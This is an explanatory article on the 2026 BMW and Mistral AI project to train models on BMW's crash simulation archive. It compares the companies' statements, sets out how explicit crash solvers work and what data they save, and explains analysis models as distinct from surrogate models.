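# BMW's partnership with Mistral AI to train models on crash simulation data

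## What BMW and Mistral AI announced in May 2026

On 28 May 2026 the German carmaker BMW Group and the French company Mistral AI announced that they would train artificial intelligence (AI) models on BMW's archive of crash simulations. A crash simulation is a computer calculation of how a vehicle deforms in a collision. Engineers run these simulations before or alongside physical crash tests. BMW has accumulated more than one petabyte (one million gigabytes) of results. The companies hope to make engineering work with this data faster and more accurate, and BMW wants to use the method in other parts of its business later.

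Crash simulation data can be used to train two different kinds of model. An analysis model helps an engineer interpret a simulation that a conventional program has already computed. A surrogate model replaces that program and predicts the outcome of the crash in far less time. BMW describes an analysis model. Mistral announced a surrogate model, Mistral Crash Dynamics or "Crashtral", in December 2026. Press coverage often confuses the two, and the imprecise wording of the May announcement could explain why.

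### The two companies

BMW Group, based in Munich, sells cars and motorcycles under the brands BMW, MINI, Rolls-Royce and BMW Motorrad. In 2025 it sold 2.46 million cars, had revenue of €133.5 billion and employed 154,540 people, according to the company profile attached to the announcement (BMW Group, 2026). It already used AI heavily, with more than 600 applications in product development, purchasing, production and customer operations, according to PYMNTS's *BMW’s AI Runs 16 Billion Daily Requests and 600 Use Cases* (2026).

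Mistral is much younger and smaller than BMW. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in 2023, and its best-known products are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants. According to ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus*, a funding round in September 2025 valued the company at €11.7 billion. Quartz reports that it employs roughly 1,000 people and is aiming for revenue of at least €1 billion in 2026, less than one per cent of BMW's annual revenue.

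### What it means to train and fine-tune a model

An AI model of the kind Mistral builds is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set by training. For example, a model might be trained to predict how far the front of a car crumples when it hits a wall at a given speed. Its parameters start out random, so its first answer might be 900 millimetres when the correct figure is 600. The training program works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the error, shifts each one a little in the better direction, and then repeats the process with the next example.

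If θ stands for the parameters and L(θ) for the error, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) points in the direction of steepest increase in the error and η is a small number that sets the length of the step. After many steps, the answers are usually close for examples that resemble the training data, but they may be badly off for other examples.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. The parameters start at the values learned in an earlier, broader round of training ("pre-training"), and training on a smaller, specialised set of examples then adjusts them. This saves data because the model does not have to learn everything again. Mistral pre-trained Crashtral on 40,000 simulations of eight vehicles, then fine-tuned it on simulations that divide the vehicle into finer pieces than any in its earlier training data. The fine-tuning took one eighteenth of the data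 that a model trained from scratch needed.

BMW and Mistral have not said whether they are using the archive to train a new model from scratch or to fine-tune one that Mistral already has. Fine-tuning seems more likely, because Mistral speaks of a "reasoning" model for BMW. A model that reasons in words needs to learn language from some source, and crash simulation files contain very little of it.

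### BMW's release of 28 May

The announcement is a press release of about 300 words. In *BMW Group and Mistral AI advance AI in crash simulation*, Benedikt Fischer says the aim is better quality, accuracy and speed in complex engineering tasks, but he gives no baseline for any of the three. He also doesn't say whether the project is meant to speed up the simulation or the engineers' work on its results. A line under the headline, "AI improves crash simulation analysis", suggests the latter.

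BMW runs thousands of virtual crash simulations every week, which over time have produced an archive of over one petabyte. The company does not break the total down by number of simulations, by vehicle or by year. A petabyte could hold many runs of a few closely related cars or fewer runs of a wide range of cars, and the difference matters a great deal for training a model. BMW calls the archive "a unique foundation for training an industrial AI model", but so far this is the data owner's own unverified claim.

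BMW also calls crash simulation "a first step" towards using specialised AI in other areas of vehicle development and along its value chain, from purchasing to sales. The release does not name those areas, but Auffray's article on the French trade site LeMagIT, *Sur l’IA industrielle, BMW repense l’analyse des crash tests*, lists aerodynamics, robotics and production processes as uses BMW is already considering.

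BMW's wider plan is to build what it calls a Large Industry Model (LIM), an AI system trained on engineering and simulation data from vehicle development and safety testing. According to Fischer, this requires deep expertise in the field and technical environments in which the AI can learn from BMW's own development processes, as well as data. Most news reports left out these additional requirements. The petabyte of data is therefore only part of what BMW has to supply, and the release does not describe how far the company has progressed with the rest.

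Franz Decker, BMW's chief information officer, is one of two executives quoted in the release. He calls industrial data "a key factor in translating artificial intelligence into value creation". BMW brings the engineering datasets and Mistral brings its ability to train models, and by combining them, Decker says, "we are building specialized AI which supports complex development tasks". His use of "are building" indicates that the model was still in development in May.

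Marjorie Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer, says that industrial AI is becoming "the new frontier for AI" and that the collaboration shows how models made for one industry "can help solve complex engineering challenges such as crash simulation". Her claim goes a little further than Decker's, because the project has only just begun and cannot yet have shown much. The two people quoted run BMW's information technology and Mistral's sales. BMW does not quote anyone who designs car bodies or signs off crash results, and those are the people who would have to trust the model's output.

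### How the other company texts differ

Mistral made its announcement on the same day, at a conference it held in Paris. Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026), a blog post covering all the news from the event, contains two sentences about BMW. Mistral calls itself "a central partner" for BMW's Large Industry Model initiative, wording that allows for other partners, and describes the product as "multimodal reasoning models on engineering data". A multimodal reasoning model works through a problem in steps and takes in several kinds of data, such as text, images and curves. Neither "multimodal" nor "reasoning" occurs in BMW's release, so Mistral's phrase is the most informative technical description either company gave that day.

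The same post suggests that BMW is not getting a surrogate model. In the next paragraph, Mistral lists "surrogate models" among the things it is working on for ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, but it doesn't use the term for BMW. The omission is probably deliberate, though a blog post is weak evidence of what a contract contains.

Mistral also has a one-paragraph customer page about the project, dated 21 May 2026, a week before the announcement. It closely matches BMW's release, including the mention of quality, accuracy and speed, but BMW describes embedding specialist knowledge "directly into the AI model", while Mistral (2026) describes embedding it "into AI workflows". A workflow can be a general model connected to search tools, databases and instructions, with no crash knowledge in the model's parameters. A reader who takes BMW's wording literally will therefore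 picture a more specialised system than Mistral's phrase implies. The two versions are compatible, since Mistral's page also mentions developing "industry-specific AI models", and the finished system may well combine both approaches.

On 7 July, BMW published a longer article for a general audience that makes the purpose clearer (BMW Group, 2026). The aim is "to analyse virtual crash tests faster", sharpen development work and improve passive safety, the protection a car gives its occupants in a collision. BMW says AI will act as a "copilot" for engineers and will not replace them. The article gives examples of what the model might identify in a simulation, such as where a structure absorbs energy. It contains no results and still describes plans: the companies "now aim to leverage" the archive, and engineers "will be able to" find their way through complex data faster. It calls the work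 "a starting point", much as the May announcement called it a first step.

Journalists have interpreted these texts differently. *BMW s'appuie sur Mistral pour simuler ses crash tests*, published in the trade magazine Le Monde Informatique on 24 June, describes the first stage as using AI to simulate impacts against obstacles, which would make the project a surrogate model. One of its subheadings also credits Mistral with the Large Industry Models, although Mistral attributes the initiative to BMW. The companies' own wording is more reliable on both points, and the July article, published two weeks later, explicitly refers to analysis.

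Coverage also differs on how far the work had progressed. The Next Web's *Mistral launches Industrial Engineering AI with Airbus, BMW and EDF* describes BMW as a customer that "is using the Mistral stack". That could be true of some other Mistral product at BMW, but it is hard to reconcile with BMW's descriptions of the crash project on launch day and six weeks later.

### What the companies did not disclose

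Quartz notes that neither the BMW agreement nor a parallel one with the aircraft maker Airbus came with financial terms. ActuIA found no contract volumes, deployment timelines or financial commitments for any of the deals that Mistral presented at the conference. Other contracts don't offer a useful price comparison either. The main Mistral-related contract in France with a public price, a framework agreement led by the state-owned Caisse des Dépôts and worth up to €140 million, covers software licences for tens of thousands of office users, which has little in common with training a model on crash data.

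BMW and Mistral also haven't said how long their partnership will last. Mistral's agreements with Airbus and the French energy company EDF each run for five years. Without a stated term, the BMW partnership could equally be a trial of one application or a long commitment.

Ownership is a larger gap, because Decker's "we are building" does not establish whether BMW will own the trained parameters, license them from Mistral or share them. It also leaves open whether Mistral may use what it learns from BMW's data in products for other carmakers. In its summit post, Mistral promises industrial customers "full control over proprietary data, IP, and production environments". That describes a product line, and the terms BMW signed may be stricter or looser.

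Sanchez points out in *BMW and Mistral AI team up to make crash testing smarter* that BMW has not announced a date for introducing the model, any effect on production or a figure for time saved. BMW has not published an accuracy test either, so there are no results to compare with its aim of better quality, accuracy and speed. That is understandable at the start of a project, but the lack of results will matter more as the months pass.

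### The state of the project in December 2026

Neither company is known to have commented on the crash project's progress in the five months after BMW's article of 7 July. The available evidence is indirect, and none of it is strong.

The most concrete account is *BMW is teaching AI how cars crash*, from the New Zealand motoring site Tarmac Life, which reports that BMW demonstrated a "Crash Intelligence" assistant that takes questions in ordinary language, retrieves the relevant simulation data and writes summaries with context from earlier tests. A multimodal reasoning model could plausibly do this for a crash engineer, but the site gives no source for the demonstration, and the assistant's name appears in neither BMW's release nor BMW's July article. Even if the account is right, a demonstration can run on a few selected simulations, so it would be little evidence about daily use. According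 to LeMagIT's summary, BMW is both developing and integrating the model ("développe et intègre"), which suggests that some connection to the company's existing systems is under way, though the extent is unclear.

Mistral's *Hallo, Deutschland!* (2026), dated 28 September, announced a new hub for research on industrial and physics AI in Munich, BMW's home city, with engineers on site to work directly for corporate customers. A local office would be useful for a project that depends on the knowledge of BMW's engineers, but the announcement doesn't show how the project is progressing.

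Mistral released Crashtral on 3 December, half a year after the BMW announcement. Mistral writes that customers and partners "are starting to evaluate the model on their own crash data", and Faisal (2026), in *Mistral Unveils Crashtral, a Physics AI That Simulates Car Crashes in Seconds*, names the carmaker Stellantis as one of them. Crashtral predicts how a car deforms in a frontal impact, whereas BMW set out to analyse simulations it has already run. The release is therefore evidence that Mistral can train a model on crash data, but not that BMW's engineers have a working tool.

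## What a crash simulation computes and what data it leaves

A crash simulation starts from a description of a car and an impact speed, and calculates how every piece of the structure moves over roughly the next tenth of a second. The program, called a solver, advances in steps of about a millionth of a second and saves only a small fraction of its results. The value of BMW's archive for training therefore depends partly on which results BMW chose to save.

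### Dividing the car into elements

Crash simulations use the finite element method because no formula directly gives the shape of a crumpled car. The method divides the vehicle into small pieces, called elements, that are simple enough to calculate one at a time. Elements meet at points called nodes, and together they form the mesh. Most of a car body is pressed sheet metal, so most elements in a crash model are shells, which are flat patches with three or four corners and a thickness that the engineer enters as a number. Bulky parts need solid elements, which are small blocks.

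*CARCRASHNET* (Elrefaie, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), an open dataset of crash simulations, provides the most detailed public figures. Its model of a Toyota Yaris has 919 parts and 393,164 nodes, and a typical element is about 16 mm long. Its model of a Chevrolet Silverado, a pickup truck, has 979,490 nodes and elements of about 10 mm. Carmakers' own models are much larger. In *Scalable vehicle crash design*, a sales page for simulation software, Siemens says today's crash models have 6 to 8 million elements and expects them to have 26 million by 2030. Mistral says models of production vehicles have over 20 million nodes. BMW has not published the size of its meshes.

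Each element needs a material law, which gives the stress in the element (the internal force per unit of area) for a given strain (the change in length relative to the original length). Steel behaves like a spring at first, with stress rising in proportion to strain. Above a certain stress it starts to deform permanently, and the stress then rises much more slowly. A good crash model also accounts for steel resisting more strongly when it deforms quickly. Some models include tearing. When an element passes its limit, the solver deletes it and a crack opens in the mesh. Some industrial models leave out tearing, as Curtosi, Ruiz Ruiz and colleagues (2026) did when they simulated a full vehicle hitting a pole sideways in *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention*.

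Parts that were separate before the crash may collide during it. The bumper can hit the radiator, which can hit the engine, and a folding rail can touch itself in places nobody could list in advance. The solver therefore keeps checking which surfaces are touching and pushes them apart with a force that grows with the overlap. Spot welds need separate treatment because they hold the body together at thousands of small points. The Yaris model has 5,656 of these connectors and the Silverado model has 7,136. In a detailed model, a weld breaks when the load on it gets too high.

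### From forces to new positions

Once the mesh is ready, the solver applies Newton's second law to every node, over and over. Abaqus' *Finite element method for explicit dynamics*, from the documentation of a solver that BMW has used for crash work, sets out the loop, which in simplified form has four stages:

1. Add up the forces on each node, including those from the surrounding elements and from contact with other parts.
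2. Divide the total by the node's mass to get its acceleration.
3. Use the acceleration to update the node's velocity, and the velocity to update its position.
4. Work out from the new positions how much each element has stretched or bent, use the material law to find its stress, and convert the stress into forces on its nodes. Then return to stage 1.

If m is the mass of a node, f the total force on it and Δt the length of the step, stages 2 and 3 come to

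a = f / m, v_new = v_old + a Δt, x_new = x_old + v_new Δt.

For example, a node in a 5 mm mesh of steel sheet 1.5 mm thick carries about 0.3 grams. A net force of 30 newtons, roughly the weight of three litres of water, accelerates it at 100,000 metres per second squared. Over a step of one microsecond, its velocity changes by 0.1 metres per second. That change shifts the node by a ten-thousandth of a millimetre during the step, and visible crumpling is the sum of a great many such shifts.

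Engineers call this method explicit because everything on the right-hand side of each equation is already known. The solver never has to solve a large set of simultaneous equations, so each step takes little computation, but the steps have to be very short.

### Why each step lasts about a microsecond

The Abaqus documentation illustrates the loop with a rod made of three elements, with a force pushing on one end. In the first step, only the node at that end moves. Its movement compresses the first element, which pushes on the next node in the second step, and the effect reaches the third node one step later. In the calculation, a disturbance therefore moves one element per step.

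In real steel, a disturbance travels at the speed of sound in the material. If it could cross more than one element in a single step, the calculation would fall behind the physics. Altair, which develops the Radioss solver, gives this as the condition for a stable calculation. With L for the length of the element and c for the speed of sound, the limit is roughly

Δt ≤ L / c.

A solver becomes unstable if its time step exceeds the limit. *The Stable Time Increment*, by Rodriguez Soler and Marti, shows this with a mass on a spring. When the step is 5 per cent too long, the error grows exponentially, and the mass swings further and further, gaining energy that has no physical source.

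Sound travels through steel at about 5,000 metres per second, so it crosses a 5 mm element in 0.005 / 5,000 seconds, or one microsecond. At one step per microsecond, a 120-millisecond crash needs about 120,000 steps. With 10 million elements, that comes to more than a trillion element calculations for one crash.

The smallest element in the mesh sets the time step for the whole car, so a single badly shaped element can slow the entire simulation. According to the Abaqus manual, halving the element size in a two-dimensional mesh makes a run eight times as long, because there are four times as many elements and twice as many time steps. For a mesh of solid blocks, the run becomes sixteen times as long.

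Engineers can shorten a run by making the smallest elements artificially heavy, which lowers the speed of sound in them and permits a longer time step. Multiplying the density by 100 allows a step ten times as long. But the added mass can distort the crash. Elrefaie and colleagues ran the Yaris model with several step settings and compared the results with those of LS-DYNA, a widely used commercial solver. Raising the step from 0.5 to 1 microsecond cut the run from 97 minutes to 48, but the peak energy absorbed by the structure rose from 6 per cent above the LS-DYNA value to 27 per cent above it. The peak force on the wall moved slightly closer to the LS-DYNA value, so an engineer who checked only that force would have picked the worse run. An archive that stores results without the solver settings lacks the information needed to spot such cases.

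### What one run costs

According to BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026), one of BMW's virtual tests can take around 30 hours on roughly 300 CPUs. BMW evidently means processor cores, because it compares this with the four to eight CPUs of an office laptop. That is about 9,000 core-hours, or about seven weeks of continuous work for a laptop with eight cores of the same speed. Mistral gives a similar range for the industry, with simulations taking hours on hundreds or thousands of cores, and up to 24 hours for the most detailed models.

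The public models take far less computing time. Elrefaie and colleagues needed 91 core-hours for each Yaris run and 298 for each Silverado run. Halving the Silverado's element size to about 5 mm would raise its computing time to roughly 2,400 core-hours, according to the rule in the Abaqus manual. That is within a factor of four of BMW's figure, and BMW's simulations can also contain airbags, seat belts and virtual dummies.

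BMW's figure of 30 hours is probably for a detailed run rather than an average one. If 2,000 of the company's weekly simulations each took 9,000 core-hours, they would occupy about 107,000 cores around the clock. A large carmaker could conceivably afford that, but it seems more likely that many of the weekly runs are smaller, covering only a single component or a seat with a dummy in it.

### How simulations and physical tests share the work

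A physical crash test destroys a prototype. According to figures from 2010 that Elrefaie and colleagues cite, Toyota carried out more than 1,600 of these tests a year, each costing about $30,000 and taking 11 working days to plan and execute. BMW runs more than 1,600 simulations a week. Carmakers therefore use simulations to compare large numbers of designs and physical tests to check the few they select.

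According to an older account on iMechanica, a website for mechanics researchers, BMW's engineers got their first results from physical tests only after the company had made the tools for series production, when changing the design is extremely expensive. Most decisions about the structure must therefore rest on simulation alone, and a mistake in reading the results can go unnoticed for a long time. Curtosi and colleagues, most of whom work for the Spanish carmaker SEAT, likewise write that simulation drives development, while physical tests are used for certification and to check the simulations.

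Simulation has also recently started to take over part of certification. In February 2026 BMW announced that Germany's motor transport authority, the KBA, had recognised its virtual crash tests as equivalent to certain physical ones, after an audit by the inspection company TÜV SÜD. Frank Bauer, who heads the virtual side of passive safety at BMW Group, says simulations have gone from a rough tool for comparing designs to a reliable source of absolute figures. The recognition covers only some of the tests a new model must pass, and BMW does not say how many.

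Euro NCAP, the organisation behind Europe's star ratings for new cars, now also awards points for simulations that the manufacturer supplies. In Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact* (2026), full-scale crashes account for 20 of the 30 points for adult dummies. Virtual tests account for 5, and the other 5 come from sled tests, in which a machine jolts the seats and dummies as a crash would. Euro NCAP awards the virtual points only if the manufacturer's simulations meet validation criteria. If they fail, it scores only the sled tests.

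### What the solver saves

The solver saves the full state of the car at only a limited number of moments, and records a few selected quantities much more often, as curves. For a mesh of 10 million nodes, the positions at a single moment take up 120 megabytes. Saving them at all 120,000 steps would take about 14 terabytes per crash, so BMW's petabyte would hold around 70 crashes.

The complete record of a simulation typically contains the following:

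| Part of the record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Input file | The mesh, material laws, welds and contacts, the solver settings, the barrier and the impact speed |
| Node positions | Where every node is at each saved moment, often with its velocity |
| Stress | The internal force per unit of area in each element |
| Plastic strain | How much each element has deformed permanently |
| Energy by part | How much of the car's energy of motion each part has absorbed |
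| Accelerations | Curves for chosen points on the body, such as the floor under the driver |
| Dummy readings | Simulated sensor values, such as head acceleration, chest compression and the force in the thigh bone |
| Engineers' reports | Pictures, curves and written conclusions about the run |

The dummy readings exist only if the simulation included a dummy. An engineer writes the reports after the simulation, and a company may well store them in a different system. BMW Group describes its archive as data on material behaviour, deformation patterns and the distribution of impact forces, and does not mention reports. It is unclear whether the petabyte includes any, which matters because the model has to explain results in words.

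How often solvers save the full state varies widely. Curtosi and colleagues used an output every 5 milliseconds of a 70-millisecond crash, or 15 moments in total. Another public dataset, SHIFT-Crash, has 13 moments over 120 milliseconds, or about one every 10 milliseconds. At 56 km/h a car covers about 15 cm in that time, so a part can buckle and fold almost completely between two saved moments. The curves fill some of the gap, but only for the points the engineer selected before the run.

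The energy curves also help show whether a run is trustworthy. Total energy is conserved in a crash, so the kinetic energy the car loses must go elsewhere, mostly into deforming metal. If the total drifts, the calculation has gone wrong. At the end of a run, the coarse Yaris model of Elrefaie and colleagues had an energy error of about 10 per cent, while a more detailed version had an error of only 1 per cent. If an archive keeps the energy curves, its owner can filter out poor runs before training a model on them.

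The input files for the three vehicles in the dataset take up 31 to 106 megabytes, compared with 1.3 to 7.4 gigabytes for the results. The input file is also the only part of the record from which a company can regenerate nearly everything else, as long as it still has a compatible solver and is willing to pay for another run. Engineers therefore have a good reason to delete the bulky results once a project has finished.

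### Plastic strain, intrusion and the occupant load criterion

Engineers reduce the millions of node positions to a few measures, three of which come up repeatedly in work on AI and crash simulation.

**Plastic strain** is the part of a deformation that remains after the load is removed. If a machine stretches a strip of steel from 100 mm to 105 mm and then lets go, the strip springs back by a fraction of a millimetre, so nearly all of the 5 per cent strain is plastic. Solvers add up the plastic strain in each element over the crash. High values show where metal has folded, and very high values suggest that it might tear. The peak value depends on the mesh, because a large element averages out a sharp fold that several small ones would capture. A strain of 20 per cent in an old, coarse model may therefore represent a different fold from the same strain in a new, finer one.

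**Intrusion** is the distance by which the structure moves into the space meant for the occupants. It can be calculated directly from node positions. Curtosi and colleagues measure the related "survival space" in a side impact as the distance between two nodes, one on the post between the front and rear doors and the other on the tunnel along the middle of the floor. In Euro NCAP's frontal tests, a car loses points if the post beside the windscreen moves back by 100 mm or more, or if the steering column moves back by 90 mm. A 100 mm rearward shift of the pedals halves the dummy's lower-leg score, and a 200 mm shift reduces it to zero.

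The **occupant load criterion** (OLC) estimates how hard the crash would be on a person in the car, without simulating a person. It treats the occupant as a point that keeps moving at the original speed while the car slows. After the point has moved 65 mm forward relative to the car, a distance that represents slack in the seat belt, an ideal restraint slows it at a constant rate so that it matches the car's speed after another 235 mm. The OLC is that deceleration in multiples of gravity (g).

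Suppose a car slows evenly from 56 km/h to rest in 80 milliseconds, a deceleration of about 20 g. The belt takes hold only after 26 milliseconds, so the occupant has to decelerate harder than the car, and the OLC is about 24 g. A car that stops more abruptly has a higher OLC even if its cabin stays intact. A stiffer front keeps the cabin intact but stops the car faster, so a design change that reduces intrusion can raise the OLC.

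Calculating OLC needs only a speed curve, so Euro NCAP's *Data Acquisition and Injury Calculation* (2026) lists it under vehicle and sled criteria, separately from the injury criteria, which use dummy measurements. In its rating, Euro NCAP calculates OLC for the trolley that the test car hits and uses it, on a scale from 25 g to 40 g, to judge how dangerous the car would be to other road users.

### How much data BMW may have kept per run

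BMW has not said how large a typical record in its archive is, but a rough estimate is possible. It starts with a full record of a modern simulation, assuming 10 million nodes, three coordinates for each node, four bytes for each coordinate and 100 saved moments:

10,000,000 × 3 × 4 bytes × 100 = 12 gigabytes.

That covers the positions alone. Stress, plastic strain and velocities would add to it, perhaps several times over.

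Fischer mentions "thousands" of simulations a week. If that means 2,000, five years would produce 520,000 runs, and a one-petabyte archive would hold about 2 gigabytes for each. On these assumptions, the average run in the archive takes up a sixth of the space that the positions alone would need.

BMW Group says it ran around 90,000 simulations for the latest 7 Series. At 12 gigabytes each, they would total about 1.1 petabytes, enough for one model line to fill the entire archive.

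Several ordinary factors could explain the gap. Saving 15 moments instead of 100, as in the SEAT study, would alone reduce the position data to 1.8 gigabytes. Compression would also make the files smaller. Many runs may cover only part of a car, and older meshes were smaller. The public models with fewer than a million nodes produce 1.3 to 7.4 gigabytes per run, even with stress and strain included. BMW's models have grown more detailed over time. According to GfxSpeak's *BMW Group Selects SIMULIA Abaqus FEA for Passive Safety Analysis*, BMW made Abaqus its only crash solver in 2004, when simulations dealt mainly with the overall behaviour of the vehicle, and only later moved towards models that include tearing metal and failing welds.

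The remaining explanation is that BMW deleted or reduced many results and kept curves, pictures or input files. This would matter most for AI, because a model cannot learn how a structure folds if the run's node positions are gone. BMW could recompute the missing results, but each run takes up to 9,000 core-hours, so it probably would not do this for hundreds of thousands of runs.

Old files may also be hard to use because they come from different solvers. Telematics Wire's *BMW to use Ansys LA-DYNA for passive safety system development* reports that BMW later adopted LS-DYNA for passive safety. If the archive goes back far enough, it contains files from at least two solvers, which store results in different formats and describe materials and welds differently.

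This estimate is not enough to determine which of these explanations is right. BMW's weekly run count and the archive's size of one petabyte are both lower bounds. At 5,000 runs a week, the average would fall to 0.8 gigabytes per run, while an archive of 1.5 petabytes would raise it to nearly 3. The estimate assumes five years of runs, but BMW has been developing its virtual methods for about twenty. The archive might also be a selection from a larger store. Most importantly, an average shows little about how the data is spread across runs. A petabyte could hold half a million small records, or it could hold positions for every node at 100 moments from about 83,000 runs and nothing from the rest.

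## Which engineering tasks the models are meant for

BMW has named three tasks for the models it is building with Mistral. All three involve analyzing completed crash simulations rather than predicting crashes in place of the solver.

### Analysis and prediction

An analysis model receives the input file of a crash simulation, the result the solver computed from it, and a question. It returns an answer, perhaps with a picture or a curve. A surrogate model receives only the input file and estimates the result the solver would compute.

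An analysis model saves engineers' time but not computing time, because the solver still has to run first. A surrogate saves computing time but may give engineers more results to interpret, such as 200 in an afternoon if a team tries 200 variants.

An engineer can also catch an analysis model's mistakes more easily than a surrogate's. The engineer can check an analysis model's finding that a weld broke after 30 milliseconds by looking at the run. Checking a surrogate's prediction requires running the solver or crashing a car, which the surrogate was meant to avoid. In practice, a team would check a few of the surrogate's predictions and trust the rest.

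Whenever BMW specifies the models' task in its own texts, it describes analysis, and in July BMW Group added the aim of spotting patterns earlier. LeMagIT's summary of Auffray's article likewise describes a foundation model (one trained on broad data and then adapted to particular uses) that specialises in analysing crash tests. A surrogate model may still follow, but BMW has not announced one with Mistral.

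The confusion in the press arose because Mistral launched a product line called Mistral for Industrial Engineering on the day of the BMW announcement. The Next Web names BMW as a launch customer and describes the technical core of the product as surrogate modelling. Both statements may be correct, but together they lead readers to conclude that BMW is buying a surrogate model.

### The three tasks BMW names

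In its July article, BMW says the model can identify, for example, where structures absorb energy, how materials behave under stress and which anomalies deserve a closer look.

Engineers try to direct the energy of a crash into parts designed to crumple. They call the sequence of parts that absorbs most of that energy the load path. Pakiman, Garcke and Schumacher (2023) explain in *Graph Extraction for Assisting Crash Simulation Data Analysis* that a solver doesn't calculate the load path, so an engineer has to work it out from the results.

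They also developed a way to automate the job. In simplified form, their program draws a box around each part of the car, links parts whose boxes overlap or lie close together, and points each link in the direction of the impact. It then works out how much energy passes along each link from a simple balance:

energy absorbed by a part = energy flowing in − energy flowing out.

The calculation starts at the parts that pass nothing on and works backwards towards the point of impact. The chain of links with the largest total is the load path. Pakiman and colleagues tried this on the front structure of a complete vehicle and used the load paths to group simulations.

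Pakiman and colleagues' method doesn't need a petabyte of training data, so ordinary software can already do part of what BMW wants from AI. A trained model could also give explanations in words and answer questions that nobody had programmed in advance, but it would have to connect the mesh with the terms engineers use. The researchers chose to work with whole parts partly because individual nodes carry little engineering meaning.

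The description "how materials behave under stress" is vaguer. Each simulation starts with a material law that specifies how the steel behaves, so a model trained on the results can learn how a rail made of that steel folds, or where the strain comes close to tearing it. The model cannot reveal that the real steel is more brittle than the material law assumes, because that would take physical tests and BMW describes the archive as simulation data.

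An anomaly could be a problem with the car, such as a rail that buckles sideways when it should fold lengthwise, or a problem with the calculation, such as a part that passes through its neighbour. An engineer needs to know about both, but they require different fixes, so a useful model would have to tell them apart.

This may be the task where BMW has the most to gain, because it involves so many runs. If the company runs 2,000 simulations a week and an engineer spends 15 minutes on each, reviewing them all takes 500 hours, which is more than a full working week for twelve people. Suppose 20 of those runs contain something an engineer should see. A model that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others would produce 18 real warnings and 99 false ones. Engineers would then open 117 runs instead of 2,000, but the model would miss two real problems, and engineers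 who had come to rely on it would be unlikely to find them.

### The "Crash Intelligence" assistant

The "Crash Intelligence" assistant reportedly answers plain-language questions about past runs, so engineers would not have to search several databases and technical documents. Tarmac Life is the only outlet known to have reported on the assistant.

The report remains poorly supported. Tarmac Life attributes the name to BMW without saying when or where the demonstration took place. BMW's May release came with a press photo, and the name could come from a caption or a screenshot, but that is a guess. The site also writes that the two companies "have developed" a system, which goes further than BMW's own texts.

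Even an accurate report would not show how much the assistant understands. A program can answer "Which runs of this model had a weld failure near the footwell?" by searching the written reports of earlier runs, without reading any node positions. Such a program would be useful in a company with hundreds of thousands of old simulations, and much easier to build than a model that can explain a new crash for which no report exists.

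### An example: why did the footwell get worse?

This example and its numbers are fictional. A team developing a new car needs space for a cable, so it moves a reinforcement plate 40 mm forward inside the left front rail, one of the two long beams that run from the bumper towards the cabin. In the next frontal crash simulation, intrusion into the driver's footwell rises by 15 mm, and an engineer wants to know why.

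| | Plate in old position | Plate in new position |
|---|---|---|
| Footwell intrusion | 62 mm | 77 mm |
| Energy absorbed by the left rail | 40 kJ | 35 kJ |
| Energy absorbed by the footwell panels | 4 kJ | 6 kJ |
| Energy absorbed by the subframe under the engine | 12 kJ | 15 kJ |

Today the engineer would start by checking that the 15 mm is real. Thin sheet metal under compression can fold in more than one way, and a tiny difference between two runs can sometimes change which way it folds. The engineer would also check that nothing else had changed, such as a panel's thickness.

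The engineer next compares the two crashes side by side to find the first moment at which they differ. Suppose that is 30 milliseconds after impact. In the old run, the rail crumples from the front in a series of folds. In the new one, it also bends near its rear end, where the plate used to be. A bend absorbs less energy than a series of folds, so the rail absorbs 5 kJ less, and the footwell panels and the subframe absorb the difference. The engineer might then ask colleagues whether they have seen this before, and would probably test the explanation with another run, for example with a longer plate. The comparison could easily take an afternoon, and the extra run might take another day.

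An analysis model would start from the same two sets of results. Ideally it would report that the rail now bends just ahead of the footwell, show when the bend begins, list the changes in energy and point to earlier cars with the same problem. It would need more than the load path. With the balance that Pakiman and colleagues use, the energy flowing from the rail into the footwell rises from 4 to 6 kJ, but the main path runs through the rail in both cases, so a program that compared only the names of the parts on the path would find no difference.

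The engineer can check most of such an answer against the files, but its claim about the cause needs more care. The bend and the extra intrusion appear together, which makes the explanation likely, but a model can describe the wrong mechanism just as fluently. The files may also miss the start of the bend if it falls between two saved moments. A further simulation is still the best test, so the model would help the engineer find an explanation faster, but the engineer would still need to confirm it.

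An engineer would use a surrogate earlier, before running the solver with the plate in its new position. The engineer would change the mesh and within seconds get a predicted shape, including an estimate of the footwell intrusion. Mistral's Crashtral demonstration lets users do this for frontal crashes by adjusting a vehicle's design and watching the predicted result. The team could try 20 positions for the plate and run full simulations of only the best two, which is how Mistral expects engineers to use the model.

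Whether this would work for a change of 15 mm depends on the size of the surrogate's errors. If each prediction is typically 10 mm out and the errors are independent, the difference between two predictions is typically out by 10 × √2, or about 14 mm, which is nearly as large as the change. Errors for two almost identical cars would probably be similar and partly cancel, so the error in the difference may be smaller. A carmaker would have to measure that error on its own vehicles.

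A surrogate does not explain its prediction in words, but an engineer can look for the reasons by changing one thing at a time and comparing the predictions. A surrogate would therefore work well with a general model, and Mistral appears to be heading in that direction. In October 2026 it announced that it was working with the chipmaker NVIDIA to combine its general model, Mistral Large 4, with physics models in engineering workflows. An engineer could then use the general model to run a prediction, interpret the result and suggest the next change. BMW has not said that it plans to use such a system for crashes.

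BMW has used predictive AI in crash work before, though, on a question close to this example. According to WardsAuto's *BMW Using AI to Plan Crash Test Performance on Drawing Board*, BMW's crash engineers began using software from the company Monolith in 2019 to predict the force on an occupant's tibia (shin bone). They trained models on existing crash data and predicted the force "accurately" for several types of crash, although the article gives no error figure. Estimating this one quantity is a much smaller task than predicting how a whole car deforms. Still, unfamiliarity with prediction is very unlikely to be the reason BMW chose analysis for the Mistral project.

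### Planned uses beyond crashes

LeMagIT lists aerodynamics, robotics and production processes as later uses. Aerodynamics is the closest to crash work. Engineers simulate airflow around a car in much the same way, by dividing space into small cells and solving equations for each, and this also produces large files that someone has to interpret. BMW similarly extended its use of Monolith's software from crash tests to aerodynamics, motorsport and driver-assistance systems.

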